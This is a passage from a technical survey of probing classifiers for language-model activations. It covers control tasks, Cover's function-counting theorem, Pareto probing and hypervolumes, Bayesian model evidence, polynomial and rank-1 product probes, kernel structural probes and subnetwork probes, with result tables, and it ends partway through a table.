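*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a sharper conflict between selectivity and other measures. Its method, which extracts labels by prompting a language model, reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes only from the probe. If the model's activations make words easy to identify, they also contribute to that accuracy.

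Newer studies tailor the control to the shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses one control that assigns a random label to each position and another that shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. To beat the second control, a probe must distinguish between activations at the same position, and all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps entire sequences of labels between inputs. On a parity task, its control probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes scored at least 99.97 per cent.

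### How much a linear probe can memorize

Linear probes have a reputation for being unable to memorize much, but in high dimensions they can memorize a great deal. Suppose a researcher has N activations with d coordinates each and labels every one plus or minus. There are 2ᴺ ways to do this. Cover's theorem, usually cited from a 1965 article by Thomas Cover, counts how many of them a flat boundary through the origin can reproduce:

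C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

The points must be in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives a proof and credits several earlier ones. It adds the points one at a time. Take a labeling of the first N points that some boundary reproduces. The new point can receive at least one of the two labels, and it can receive either if one of the suitable boundaries passes through it, since a slight tilt then puts it on whichever side one likes. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so

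C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

and repeating this step leads to the formula.

The four corners of the XOR square provide a simple check of the formula. Here N = 4, and d = 3 because a linear probe's constant acts as the weight of a third coordinate that always equals 1. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings. A linear probe cannot produce the other two, which are "a equals b" and its opposite. Adding the product ab as a fourth coordinate lets it produce all 16.

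Dividing the formula by 2ᴺ gives the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If N is no larger than d, this chance is 100 per cent, so a linear probe can fit any labels. The chance is exactly one half at N = 2d, and it drops steeply around that point when d is large. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives a bell-curve approximation. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, it gives about 98 per cent at 8,000 examples and about 1 per cent at 8,400. A linear probe on such activations can therefore fit thousands of random labels without error. If the activations occupy only 500 dimensions, the chance falls to one half at 1,000 examples.

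A probe can fit its training labels without being able to predict new ones. Cover also showed that with random labels and fewer than about 2d examples, almost every new point is ambiguous in high dimensions, meaning that some boundaries that fit all the training data put it on one side and others put it on the other. A perfect score on 4,000 training examples is therefore very weak evidence that a probe with 4,096 weights can predict new labels, and a good score on fresh examples is much stronger evidence. Control tasks are an exception because the words the probe memorized appear again in the test sentences.

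The count also applies to curved boundaries whose equations are linear in their coefficients. The halfway point is still two examples per coefficient, so it rises from about 8,000 examples for a linear boundary in 4,096 dimensions to about 16.8 million for a quadratic one, which has about 8.4 million coefficients. The theorem doesn't apply to an MLP with a trained hidden layer, because the MLP's output is not linear in its weights.

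### Families, trained probes and training bias

Pimentel and colleagues distinguish the complexity of a probe family from that of a single trained probe. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units can compute any linear score for 45 tags, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) means that two hidden units per tag are enough. Training may well produce a nearly linear MLP, even though its family can memorize far more. Cover's theorem applies to the family, and the nuclear norm of a particular W measures the complexity of one trained probe.

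Capacity, which is what a family of probes can represent at all, differs from bias, which is what training tends to find within that family. Factoring W into two thin matrices limits capacity because it caps the rank of W, however much data there is. A penalty on the nuclear norm rules out no weights but biases training toward small ones, so training can still produce large weights if they reduce the loss enough. Shuffled-label accuracy can't fully separate capacity from bias, since a probe may fail to memorize a label either because no weights would fit it or because training didn't find them.

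Dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity when Hewitt and Liang tested it. At a rate of 0.4, it did not stop their MLP with one hidden layer from memorizing random tags. Accuracy on those tags was 93.4 per cent with dropout and 92.8 per cent without it. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, helped only at some settings. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6 per cent and left accuracy on the real tags almost unchanged, at 97.2 per cent.

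## Plotting accuracy against complexity

Hewitt and Liang could shrink their MLP's hidden layer with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. More often, the simpler probe is also less accurate, and the researcher has to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues try to avoid that decision by training many probes and reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

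### From many probes to one curve

The researcher trains probes of varying complexity on the same activations, for instance by raising the penalty on the nuclear norm in steps, and plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity. The researcher then discards every probe if another is both simpler and more accurate. The remaining probes make up the Pareto frontier, which gives the best accuracy found under any limit on complexity.

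One graph can show the frontiers for several representations. If BERT's frontier were above fastText's everywhere, the best probe on BERT would be more accurate than the best probe on fastText at any limit on complexity, and BERT would "dominate" fastText.

Pimentel and colleagues also turn each frontier into a single number, the Pareto hypervolume. With two axes, this is the area of the graph that lies below and to the right of at least one probe. That region has no right-hand edge, so the researcher has to set an upper limit on complexity.

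Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1. A researcher has three probes on representation A, at (0.1, 0.60), (0.4, 0.80) and (0.8, 0.85), and two on representation B, at (0.1, 0.70) and (0.5, 0.75), with complexity first in each pair. The best available accuracy is then:

| Limit on complexity | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.1 | no probe | no probe |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
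| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Multiplying the width of each step by its height gives the areas:

A: 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.67

B: 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.655

A has the larger hypervolume, but B is ten points more accurate for probes with complexity below 0.4. The curves cross at 0.4, which the hypervolumes alone don't show. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advise against publishing hypervolumes without the curves.

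### Why one axis is not enough

If researchers choose probes by accuracy alone, the ideal is a perfect probe. By the information-theoretic result, that probe measures the information a sentence carries about its tags, regardless of which network produced the activations. In practice, this criterion also turns probing into a competition to build the best part-of-speech tagger.

Choosing a probe by simplicity alone works no better. The simplest linear probe has all its weights at zero and makes the same prediction for every input. A slightly more complex probe can use only a little of what a vector contains, and for part-of-speech labeling the most useful information is the word's identity. A one-hot vector, which has a single 1 in a position reserved for one word and zeros elsewhere, gives that identity directly. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, very simple probes were most accurate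 on one-hot vectors. Judged by simplicity alone, one-hot vectors would therefore seem to encode more grammar than BERT does.

### Part-of-speech labeling

Pimentel and colleagues tested the method in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. They compared BERT, fastText, one-hot vectors and a fixed random vector for each word. In English they added ALBERT and RoBERTa, two models closely related to BERT. For each combination of language, representation and task they trained 100 linear probes, half with a penalty on the nuclear norm and half with a limit on the rank. They also trained 50 MLPs with up to five hidden layers, between 32 and 1,024 hidden units, and dropout of up to 0.5. To measure how much each MLP could memorize, they trained the same architecture again on shuffled labels.

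For part-of-speech labeling, with the nuclear norm as the measure of complexity, Pimentel and colleagues report that fastText and one-hot vectors dominate BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This can be true only of the two taken together, because one-hot vectors alone have a smaller hypervolume than BERT in all three languages (0.84 against 0.85 in Basque, for example). If their curve lay above BERT's throughout, their hypervolume would be larger. In English, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes and ALBERT for more complex ones.

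Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task. MLPs that could memorize little were about as accurate as those that could memorize a lot, so there was hardly any trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They also tried a dictionary lookup, which gives each word its most common tag in the training data and unknown words the most common tag overall. Its accuracy ranged from 72 per cent in Marathi to 87 per cent in Finnish. BERT's sensitivity to context can improve accuracy only on the words that the lookup gets wrong.

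The lookup did worse on dependency arc labeling, scoring between 58 and 68 per cent. In this task, the probe is given two linked words and predicts the grammatical relation between them, such as subject or object. BERT mostly scored slightly higher than fastText.

### Dependency parsing

Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend a harder task, dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the links itself. For each word in a sentence it must choose the head, the word on which the first one grammatically depends. In "the dog barked", the head of "dog" is "barked". The probe passes every word's vector through two MLPs, one for the word's role as a possible head and one for its role as a dependent. For each pair of words it then computes a score

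score(i, j) = headᵢ · W · dependentⱼ

and a softmax over i turns the scores into probabilities for the head of word j. Accuracy is the share of words that receive the right head. The original parser on which they based this probe also had a recurrent network to combine information across the sentence. They removed it, so that knowledge of the context had to come mainly from the vectors.

With memorization of shuffled labels as the measure of complexity, the hypervolumes were:

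| Language | BERT | fastText | Random | One-hot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

By the same measure, BERT's lead over fastText in English grows from 0.04 on part-of-speech labeling to 0.11 on arc labeling and 0.17 on parsing. In Finnish it grows from zero to 0.02 and then 0.13. Both trends support the claim that there was a real difference that easy tasks didn't reveal. ALBERT and RoBERTa, at 0.57 and 0.54, also did far better than fastText in English.

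Pimentel and colleagues do not explain why Marathi is an exception. One possible cause is a small training set, which makes almost any probe look complex under the memorization measure. BERT's hypervolumes for part-of-speech labeling fit this explanation. In Marathi, the hypervolume drops from 0.80 under the nuclear norm to 0.50 under the memorization measure, while in Basque it drops only from 0.85 to 0.71.

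In the English row, fastText surprisingly scores only 0.01 more than random vectors, which carry no information except the identity of the word. Either fastText's information about which words behave alike helps little in finding heads, or the hypervolume barely reflects that help.

A harder task does not solve the problem at the simple end of the axis either. When Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of the parsing probes by nuclear norm, one-hot vectors again gave the highest accuracy among the most restricted probes. A harder task also needs a more complex probe, which brings back Hewitt and Liang's worry that the probe has learned the task.

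### How far the result depends on the researcher's choices

The choice of complexity measure can change which representation wins. These are the hypervolumes for part-of-speech labeling, with BERT first and fastText second:

| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
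| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

Only English and Turkish have the same winner in every column. In Basque and Finnish, fastText wins under the nuclear norm and BERT wins under rank. Part of this difference may come from the scale of the vectors, which affects the nuclear norm but not the rank. *Pareto Probing* does not mention putting BERT's and fastText's vectors on a common scale.

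One-hot vectors had a further advantage because Pimentel and colleagues let training adjust the vectors that stood for one-hot words along with the probe, while keeping the other representations fixed. The penalty in their formula applies only to the probe's matrix W, so the word vectors could grow or take on useful structure without adding to the measured complexity. In Basque part-of-speech labeling, one-hot vectors score 0.84 under the nuclear norm, compared with 0.58 for random vectors. When complexity is measured by memorization, which adjustable word vectors make easier, one-hot vectors score 0.57 and random ones 0.63. The nuclear norm's omission of the word vectors may therefore partly explain why one-hot vectors did surprisingly well with simple probes.

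Some methods are hard to place on the complexity axis. Belinkov describes techniques that read grammatical structure from a model's attention weights without training any new parameters. He suggests putting them at the low end, but adds that one could also count the complexity of the parsing algorithm they use.

The upper limit on complexity also affects the comparison. Pimentel and colleagues capped the nuclear norm at 400 when computing hypervolumes. In the example with representations A and B, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.8 changes the areas to 0.50 for A and 0.505 for B, which puts B ahead. If the limit is very high, most of the area lies to the right of the last probe, and the ranking depends mainly on which representation has the highest accuracy. Only the simplest probes count when the limit is very low. Setting the limit therefore requires deciding how to weigh accuracy against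 simplicity, which the method was supposed to avoid.

Rescaling the complexity axis has a similar effect. Replacing every complexity in the example with its square root leaves the order of the probes unchanged, so the same probes stay on each frontier, but the areas become 0.489 for A and 0.493 for B. The frontier requires only a ranking of probes from simple to complex, while the hypervolume also requires meaningful distances between them.

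A frontier's area also depends on which probes were trained. Without its simplest probe, A's area would fall from 0.67 to 0.49. One more probe on B, at (0.2, 0.76), would raise B's area from 0.655 to 0.678, above A's. *Pareto Optimization to Accelerate Multi-Objective Virtual Screening* (2023), which uses hypervolume in computer searches for promising molecules, warns that the measure can be very sensitive to outliers and can vary considerably between repeated experiments. Pimentel and colleagues trained equal numbers of probes on each representation, which keeps the comparison fair, but they give one hypervolume per setting with no margin of error, so it is unclear whether a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 would remain if the probes were retrained.

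### Choosing the best probe for each representation

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, object that Pareto probing depends on a choice of complexity measure. They replace the curve with the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a type of probe assigns to the correct labels before any training:

p(labels | h, P) = ∫ p(labels | h, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

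Here h stands for the activations, θ for the probe's weights, and P for an architecture together with a prior over its weights. The integral averages over all the weights the probe might have. A type of probe gives the labels a low probability if it is too simple, because few or none of its weight settings produce them, or if it is too complex, because it spreads probability over a great many other labelings.

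The four corners of the XOR square show both effects. A linear probe can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible labelings, and a suitable MLP can reproduce all 16. If each probe's prior gives equal probability to every labeling the probe can reproduce, a labeling that both can reproduce has probability 1/14 under the linear probe and 1/16 under the MLP, so the evidence favours the linear probe. The XOR labeling has probability 0 under the linear probe and 1/16 under the MLP, so the evidence favours the MLP.

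Immer and colleagues found the type of probe with the highest evidence for each representation, then compared the representations by those values. They tested linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers on 28 tasks. On tasks about single words and pairs of words, the best probe usually had a hidden layer. The main exception was random vectors, for which a linear probe that always predicts the most common label was enough. Random vectors never beat trained ones, but they were a weaker baseline than the random vectors in *Pareto Probing*. Immer and colleagues drew a new vector for every occurrence of a word, so the vectors did not identify the word.

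In these results, fastText beat BERT on every single-word task in Turkish. It had also beaten BERT on Turkish part-of-speech labeling under all three measures in the table above, and the new results make it unlikely that the earlier finding was an artefact of the nuclear norm. Immer and colleagues suggest that the language is the reason. Turkish builds words from long chains of endings, and fastText builds a word's vector from the vectors of its parts. BERT did better than fastText on arc labeling in every language they tested.

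They also found that linear probes can be too complex. On German part-of-speech labeling with BERT, a linear probe with too weak a penalty on its weights fitted the training data much better than new data. When they gave each weight its own penalty on the English version of the task, training pushed many weights to almost zero.

The claim to have avoided a complexity measure is only partly right, because the model evidence depends on the prior over the weights and is therefore open to the same objection as description length. Immer and colleagues reduce the problem by using the data to set the strength of the weight penalty, but they still choose the architectures and the form of the prior. Their method also gives each representation a single number, which cannot show whether one representation is better for simple probes and another for complex ones.

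### Later alternatives to the full curve

More recent work on language models often pairs accuracy with description length. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty language model training runs, cites *Pareto Probing* on the problem that probes can learn to match random vectors to labels. It reports an accuracy score and a description-length ratio for its probes instead of a frontier. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes where possible, comparing them with probes on random representations, and using description length to weigh accuracy against complexity.

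In computer vision, researchers also weigh accuracy against the number of parameters they have to train. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares probes for image models that spread useful information across many image patches. A linear probe on one summary vector can miss much of this information. The paper proposes a probe that learns several query vectors, uses each to weight the patches, and passes the weighted averages to a linear classifier. With 768 coordinates per patch and 32 queries, computing the weights takes 24,576 parameters, against 590,592 in a standard design with a learned query. The paper reports higher accuracy than linear probing and earlier attention-based probes across several benchmarks. Parameter count is a sensible axis for the paper's goal of evaluating image models efficiently, though it indicates little about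 how much a probe can memorize.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose an alternative to the Pareto curve, which Pimentel had proposed two years earlier. They describe the curve as a compromise between advocates of simple and of powerful probes, and note that work on ease of extraction does not establish how the model uses the information. They propose copying a component of the network and training the copy as a probe, so that the network's design sets the probe's complexity. To find out how much syntax an attention head could extract, they trained a probe with the form of an attention head to recover a sentence's dependency tree.

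They estimated that English sentences contain 31.2 bits of information about their syntax trees, and the probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT. A more restricted probe, which used the same matrix for both words in a pair, extracted only 23 bits. Choosing this probe for its simplicity would therefore have meant underestimating what an attention head can extract from BERT's activations by about 5 bits. However, when they replaced the trained probe's weights with those from BERT's own attention heads, no single head produced anything close to a syntax tree.

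## Probe families between linear maps and deep classifiers

The attention-head probe is one of several designs that can express more than a linear probe but far less than a large MLP. Others multiply linear scores together, transform a learned distance, pass the activation through a narrow layer, or switch off parts of the probed model.

### The symmetry argument for polynomials

A polynomial probe of degree 2, or full quadratic, adds every product of two coordinates to a linear score:

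hᵀQh + w·h + c

where Q is a symmetric matrix of weights. In the XOR example it can compute ab. There are many other ways to bend a boundary, but Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that polynomials have a special claim.

Their argument starts with two language models that give every possible next token the same score on every input. In each model, a readout matrix computes these scores from the final activation. With Λ and h for one model and Λ′ and h′ for the other,

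Λ′h′(x) = Λh(x) for every input x

Suppose that both activations have d coordinates, that the values of h span all d dimensions, and that each readout depends on every direction of its activation. Then some d tokens have linearly independent rows in Λ. The same rows of Λ′ are also independent, so the d equations for these tokens have exactly one solution for h′, which is h multiplied by an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. If the readouts also add a constant to each score, the activations may also differ by a fixed shift, and the map between them is then affine (a matrix multiplication plus a shift).

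Lee and Kondor argue that, since the two models behave identically, if a probe finds a property in one, some probe in the same family should find it in the other. Linear probes meet this condition, because w·(Ah + t) + c is again a weighted sum of the coordinates of h plus a constant. Quadratic probes restricted to fifty chosen products of coordinates don't meet it, because replacing x₁ with x₁ + x₂ turns x₁² into x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², and the fifty products may not include x₁x₂ and x₂².

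Lee and Kondor then ask which probe families are unchanged by every invertible affine map. They consider only finite-dimensional linear spaces of continuous functions, in which every probe is a weighted sum of functions from one finite list. They prove that any such family that is unchanged by these maps, and contains more than the zero function, consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as the degree 1 case.

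The proof rules out the alternatives in steps. A family that stays the same under shifts can contain only polynomials, exponentials, sines and cosines, and their products. Requiring it to stay the same when the coordinates are stretched leaves only polynomials, because a family with eˣ would also need e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and no finite list of functions generates them all. Finally, mixing the coordinates of one polynomial of the highest degree produces all the others of that degree, and taking derivatives produces those of lower degree.

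The theorem depends heavily on the requirement that the probe family be a finite-dimensional linear space. The family of MLPs with ten hidden units is also unchanged by affine maps of the input, since new first-layer weights can absorb the map. But the sum of two such MLPs may need twenty hidden units, so the family is not a linear space and the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a small MLP depends on the choice of coordinates.

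The symmetry argument also covers only the final activation. Two networks can agree on every output even though, at layer 3, one stores a·u + b·v and the other stores a·u + b·v + ab·t. The first network's four possible activations lie in a plane, and any affine map keeps them in a plane. The second network's four activations do not lie in a plane, so no affine map can turn the first set into the second. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have different symmetries, yet most of their experiments on real text use middle layers.

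### Products of two linear scores

A polynomial of degree ℓ in d coordinates has (d + ℓ choose ℓ) coefficients. With 512 coordinates, that makes 513 for degree 1, 131,841 for degree 2 and about 22.6 million for degree 3. Lee and Kondor trained probes to tell singular words from plural ones on Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. The full quadratic took 44 minutes to train and the linear probe took 38 seconds, but the quadratic was no more accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.917, compared with 0.919 for the linear probe. On a model with 768 coordinates, the full quadratic did not finish within their computing budget.

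A rank-1 product is much cheaper:

(u·h + u₀)(v·h + v₀)

In the XOR example, with u and v as the two feature directions and both constants at zero, this is exactly ab. A rank-R probe adds up R such products. Unlike a short list of coordinate products, these families survive affine maps, because each factor remains a linear score. In their experiments Lee and Kondor add a separate linear score to the product. For a single score on activations with 512 coordinates, the parameter counts are:

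| Probe | Function | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | w·h + c | 513 |
| Rank-1 product | (u·h + u₀)(v·h + v₀) | 1,026 |
| MLP with 2 hidden units | w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + c | 1,029 |
| Rank-1 product plus linear score | α(u·h + u₀)(v·h + v₀) + w·h + c | 1,540 |
| Full quadratic | hᵀQh + w·h + c | 131,841 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + c | 514,001 |

Using fewer parameters makes the probe harder to train. A full quadratic is linear in its coefficients, so fitting it is a convex problem, but fitting a product of two unknown scores is not. For classification, Lee and Kondor trained each product probe from 30 to 50 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also tested the probes on a synthetic task, computing a rectangle's area from its width and height, which a rank-1 product can represent exactly. The trained rank-1 probe explained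 98.4 per cent of the variance with 196 parameters, while a full quadratic with 2,145 explained all of it. Lee and Kondor suspect that imperfect training caused the shortfall.

### What the products can find

On a synthetic XOR target in 64 dimensions, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, while a full quadratic probe scored 1.000. A linear boundary can reach 75 per cent on this target, but the linear probe didn't because it was trained to minimize log loss, and no linear probe can achieve a lower log loss here than guessing.

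Lee and Kondor extended the test to higher degrees by placing 2N points around a circle with alternating labels. When N = 2, the four points form the XOR square. The labels change 2N times around the circle, but a polynomial of degree N − 1 can change sign there at most 2N − 2 times, so only a polynomial of degree N or higher can separate them. Results from the trained probes confirmed this for every N from 2 to 8.

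A property's degree is harder to determine in a real network. Lee and Kondor gave two Pythia models sentences stating whether A, B and C were true, trained a linear probe for each of the three facts, and fitted polynomials to the probes' scores. The XOR of A and B needed degree 2 at every layer they tested, and the parity of all three needed degree 3. They conclude that the required degree depends on the task, not the layer. However, the polynomials used only the three scores. If a layer had stored the XOR along a separate direction, as LLaMA-2-13B seems to do in Marks's experiment, a linear probe on the whole activation could have found it, and degree 1 would have been enough.

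The largest gains on real text came from subject–verb agreement, where the label is whether a subject and a verb have the same grammatical number. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for features such as number, tense and part of speech, and applied them to both words. A second classifier, the head, then predicted agreement from the resulting 60 scores. The heads thus act on the scores of linear probes at two tokens, not directly on the activations. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance:

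| Model | Linear head | Full quadratic head | Rank-1 head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic can represent everything the rank-1 head can, so its lower scores suggest overfitting. It had 1,830 features and 4,000 training pairs, and its training AUROC was at least 0.995 in every model. The rank-1 head's training AUROC was never more than 0.03 above its test AUROC. The two heads scored almost the same on a task with only two input scores, which is consistent with overfitting because a full quadratic then has just six coefficients. The task was to detect when a model had complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one, which is an XOR of risk and refusal. The full quadratic reached 0.974 and the rank-1 head 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear head.

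A linear head should do no better than chance on a balanced XOR, so the figures of about 0.74 for agreement suggest that the four combinations were not equally common. If most words are singular, most agreeing pairs are two singular words, and a head that adds up the evidence for "singular" will beat chance.

These results don't show that Pythia represents agreement. Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence to stop the heads from recognizing words from the same sentence. The model never processed the two words together, so it cannot have compared them. Its activations contain each word's grammatical number, and the rank-1 head compares them, just as the MLP probe did the multiplication in the XOR example. In Pythia-410m, a fixed rule that applied thresholds to the probe scores already reached a balanced accuracy of 0.805.

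The heads also benefit from the grammatical labels used to train the 30 probes. Without the probes' scores, a classifier trained on the raw activations of both words and their coordinate-by-coordinate products reached an AUROC of only 0.723 on Pythia-410m. This result does not show how well a rank-1 product would do on raw activations, because coordinate-by-coordinate products depend on the choice of coordinates.

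### Kernel probes

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, make a probe nonlinear without adding weights to it. They start from the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019 and which predicts distances instead of labels. The distance between two words in a sentence's dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. The structural probe learns a matrix B that makes

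‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

as close as possible to that number for words i and j. An algorithm then recovers a tree by connecting all the words with the shortest possible links.

A kernel κ is a function of two activations that equals the dot product of their images under some transformation φ. It gives the distance between the images without anyone having to compute φ:

‖φ(hᵢ) − φ(hⱼ)‖² = κ(hᵢ, hᵢ) − 2κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) + κ(hⱼ, hⱼ)

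White and colleagues tried four kernels:

| Kernel | κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) |
| --- | --- |
| Linear | (Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ) |
| Polynomial | ((Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ) + c)ᵖ |
| Radial basis function (RBF) | exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²) |
| Sigmoid | tanh(a(Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ) + b) |

With a linear kernel, the probe is the same as the original structural probe. Apart from constants such as σ, every version has the same parameters, the entries of B. White and colleagues note that this keeps complexity constant only if complexity means the number of parameters. They could not use Hewitt and Liang's selectivity as a check, because those control tasks label single words and this probe reconstructs whole trees.

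They tested the probes on the final layer of multilingual BERT in six languages. The table compares the linear and RBF versions by the percentage of tree links they got right, and by how well the predicted distances matched the true order of distances (a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect):

| Language | Links, linear | Links, RBF | Order, linear | Order, RBF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
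| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe found more links than the linear probe in every language. The polynomial kernel improved on the linear one only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid kernel did worse in every language. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly.

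The formula for the RBF distance casts doubt on that conclusion. If D is the linear distance ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖, the squared RBF distance is

2 − 2exp(−D² / 2σ²)

which rises whenever D rises. For any given B, the two probes therefore rank all pairs of words in the same order. The recovered tree depends only on this order, and so does the rank correlation. The linear probe could thus build every tree that the RBF probe builds, simply by using the same B. What the RBF kernel changes is which B the training finds, so the gain reflects training bias and not a greater capacity to express trees.

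White and colleagues' explanation of the mixed results fits this reading. The RBF distance can't exceed 2, though distances in a tree can, and its gradient shrinks for words that are far apart. Training therefore concentrates on closely linked words, which helps the probe find links but not rank distant pairs.

White and colleagues also suggest that the RBF kernel works well because it resembles attention. BERT's attention from one word to another is proportional to exp((Khᵢ)·(Qhⱼ)/√k), where K and Q are learned matrices and k is the dimension they project into. If every vector Bh has length one and σ² = √k, the RBF kernel is proportional to exp((Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ)/√k). The resemblance is loose, since attention uses two different matrices and does not fix the lengths of the vectors. The activations also came from the last layer, so they are not the input to any attention layer. White and colleagues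 argue that each layer only adds to its input, so the last layer's activations should have much the same geometry as earlier ones. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) simplifies the design of their kernel probes.

### Narrow MLPs

An MLP with two hidden units has almost the same number of parameters as a rank-1 product, and both solve the XOR square, but the MLP can fail when the features vary in strength. The MLP from the XOR example computes |a + b| − 1, which works as long as a and b are close to 1 or −1. If a = 3 and b = −1, it gives +1 and wrongly classifies a and b as having the same sign, while the product gives −3. Four hidden units are enough to compute |a + b| − |a − b|, which always has the same sign as ab. With 512 coordinates, this larger MLP has 2,057 parameters.

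Small MLPs can also be unreliable to train. Lee and Kondor took a 29-dimensional summary of Pythia-70m's activations and changed its coordinates with 20 random affine maps, retraining every probe after each one. The rank-1 probe averaged an AUROC of 0.985, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across the maps. An MLP with a matched number of parameters averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.188. Affine maps don't change which functions the MLP family can represent, so the instability must come from how the MLP was trained.

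Cao and colleagues narrow an MLP by limiting the rank of its first layer:

ReLU(LayerNorm(UVᵀh))

For BERT, U and V each have 768 rows and r columns, so the probe maps the activation to r numbers and then to a hidden layer of 768 units. LayerNorm shifts and rescales the values in that layer to a standard mean and spread. Cao and colleagues varied r from 1 to 768, which gives the two matrices between 1,536 and about 1.2 million parameters in total. At r = 1, the hidden layer depends on a single number, and LayerNorm removes that number's size and leaves only its sign, so a part-of-speech classifier on top can choose between at most two tags.

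### Subnetwork probes

Cao and colleagues used these MLPs as the baseline for a different method, the subnetwork probe, which searches for a part of the model that can do the task. The model's weights φ stay fixed, and the search learns a mask Z that multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1:

classifier(model(x; φ × Z))

A mask value of 0 switches a weight off. Gradient descent can't train a binary mask directly, so Cao and colleagues draw each mask value at random from a distribution that has a good chance of giving exactly 0 or 1, and train the parameter that shifts this distribution. They add a penalty on the expected share of nonzero mask values to encourage small subnetworks, and train the classifier on top at the same time.

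A switch can control a single weight, the 768 weights of a neuron, or a whole matrix. BERT's layers contain the equivalent of 72 matrices of 768 by 768, so there are 72 switches with one per matrix, 55,296 with one per neuron, and about 42 million with one per weight.

Cao and colleagues plotted accuracy against complexity in bits and found that the subnetwork probe was more accurate than the MLP at every level of complexity, even when they counted each MLP parameter as one bit. For part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, the subnetwork probe did well with only 72 bits, while the MLP lost accuracy sharply when limited to about 20,000 bits.

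At the low end, this comparison favours the subnetwork probe. With all 72 switches on, it is a classifier trained on BERT's complete final activations, whereas the smallest MLP passes on the sign of one number. Much of the accuracy at 72 bits may therefore come from the classifier, which the bit count excludes. For parsing, that classifier is itself a substantial model, similar to the parsing probe in *Pareto Probing*.

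Cao and colleagues also ran random-initialization baselines. In one they reset BERT's layers to random weights but kept its trained word embeddings, and in the other they reset both. These are the results with one switch per neuron and an MLP of full rank, with accuracy for tagging and standard scores out of 100 for parsing and for named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organizations):

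| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
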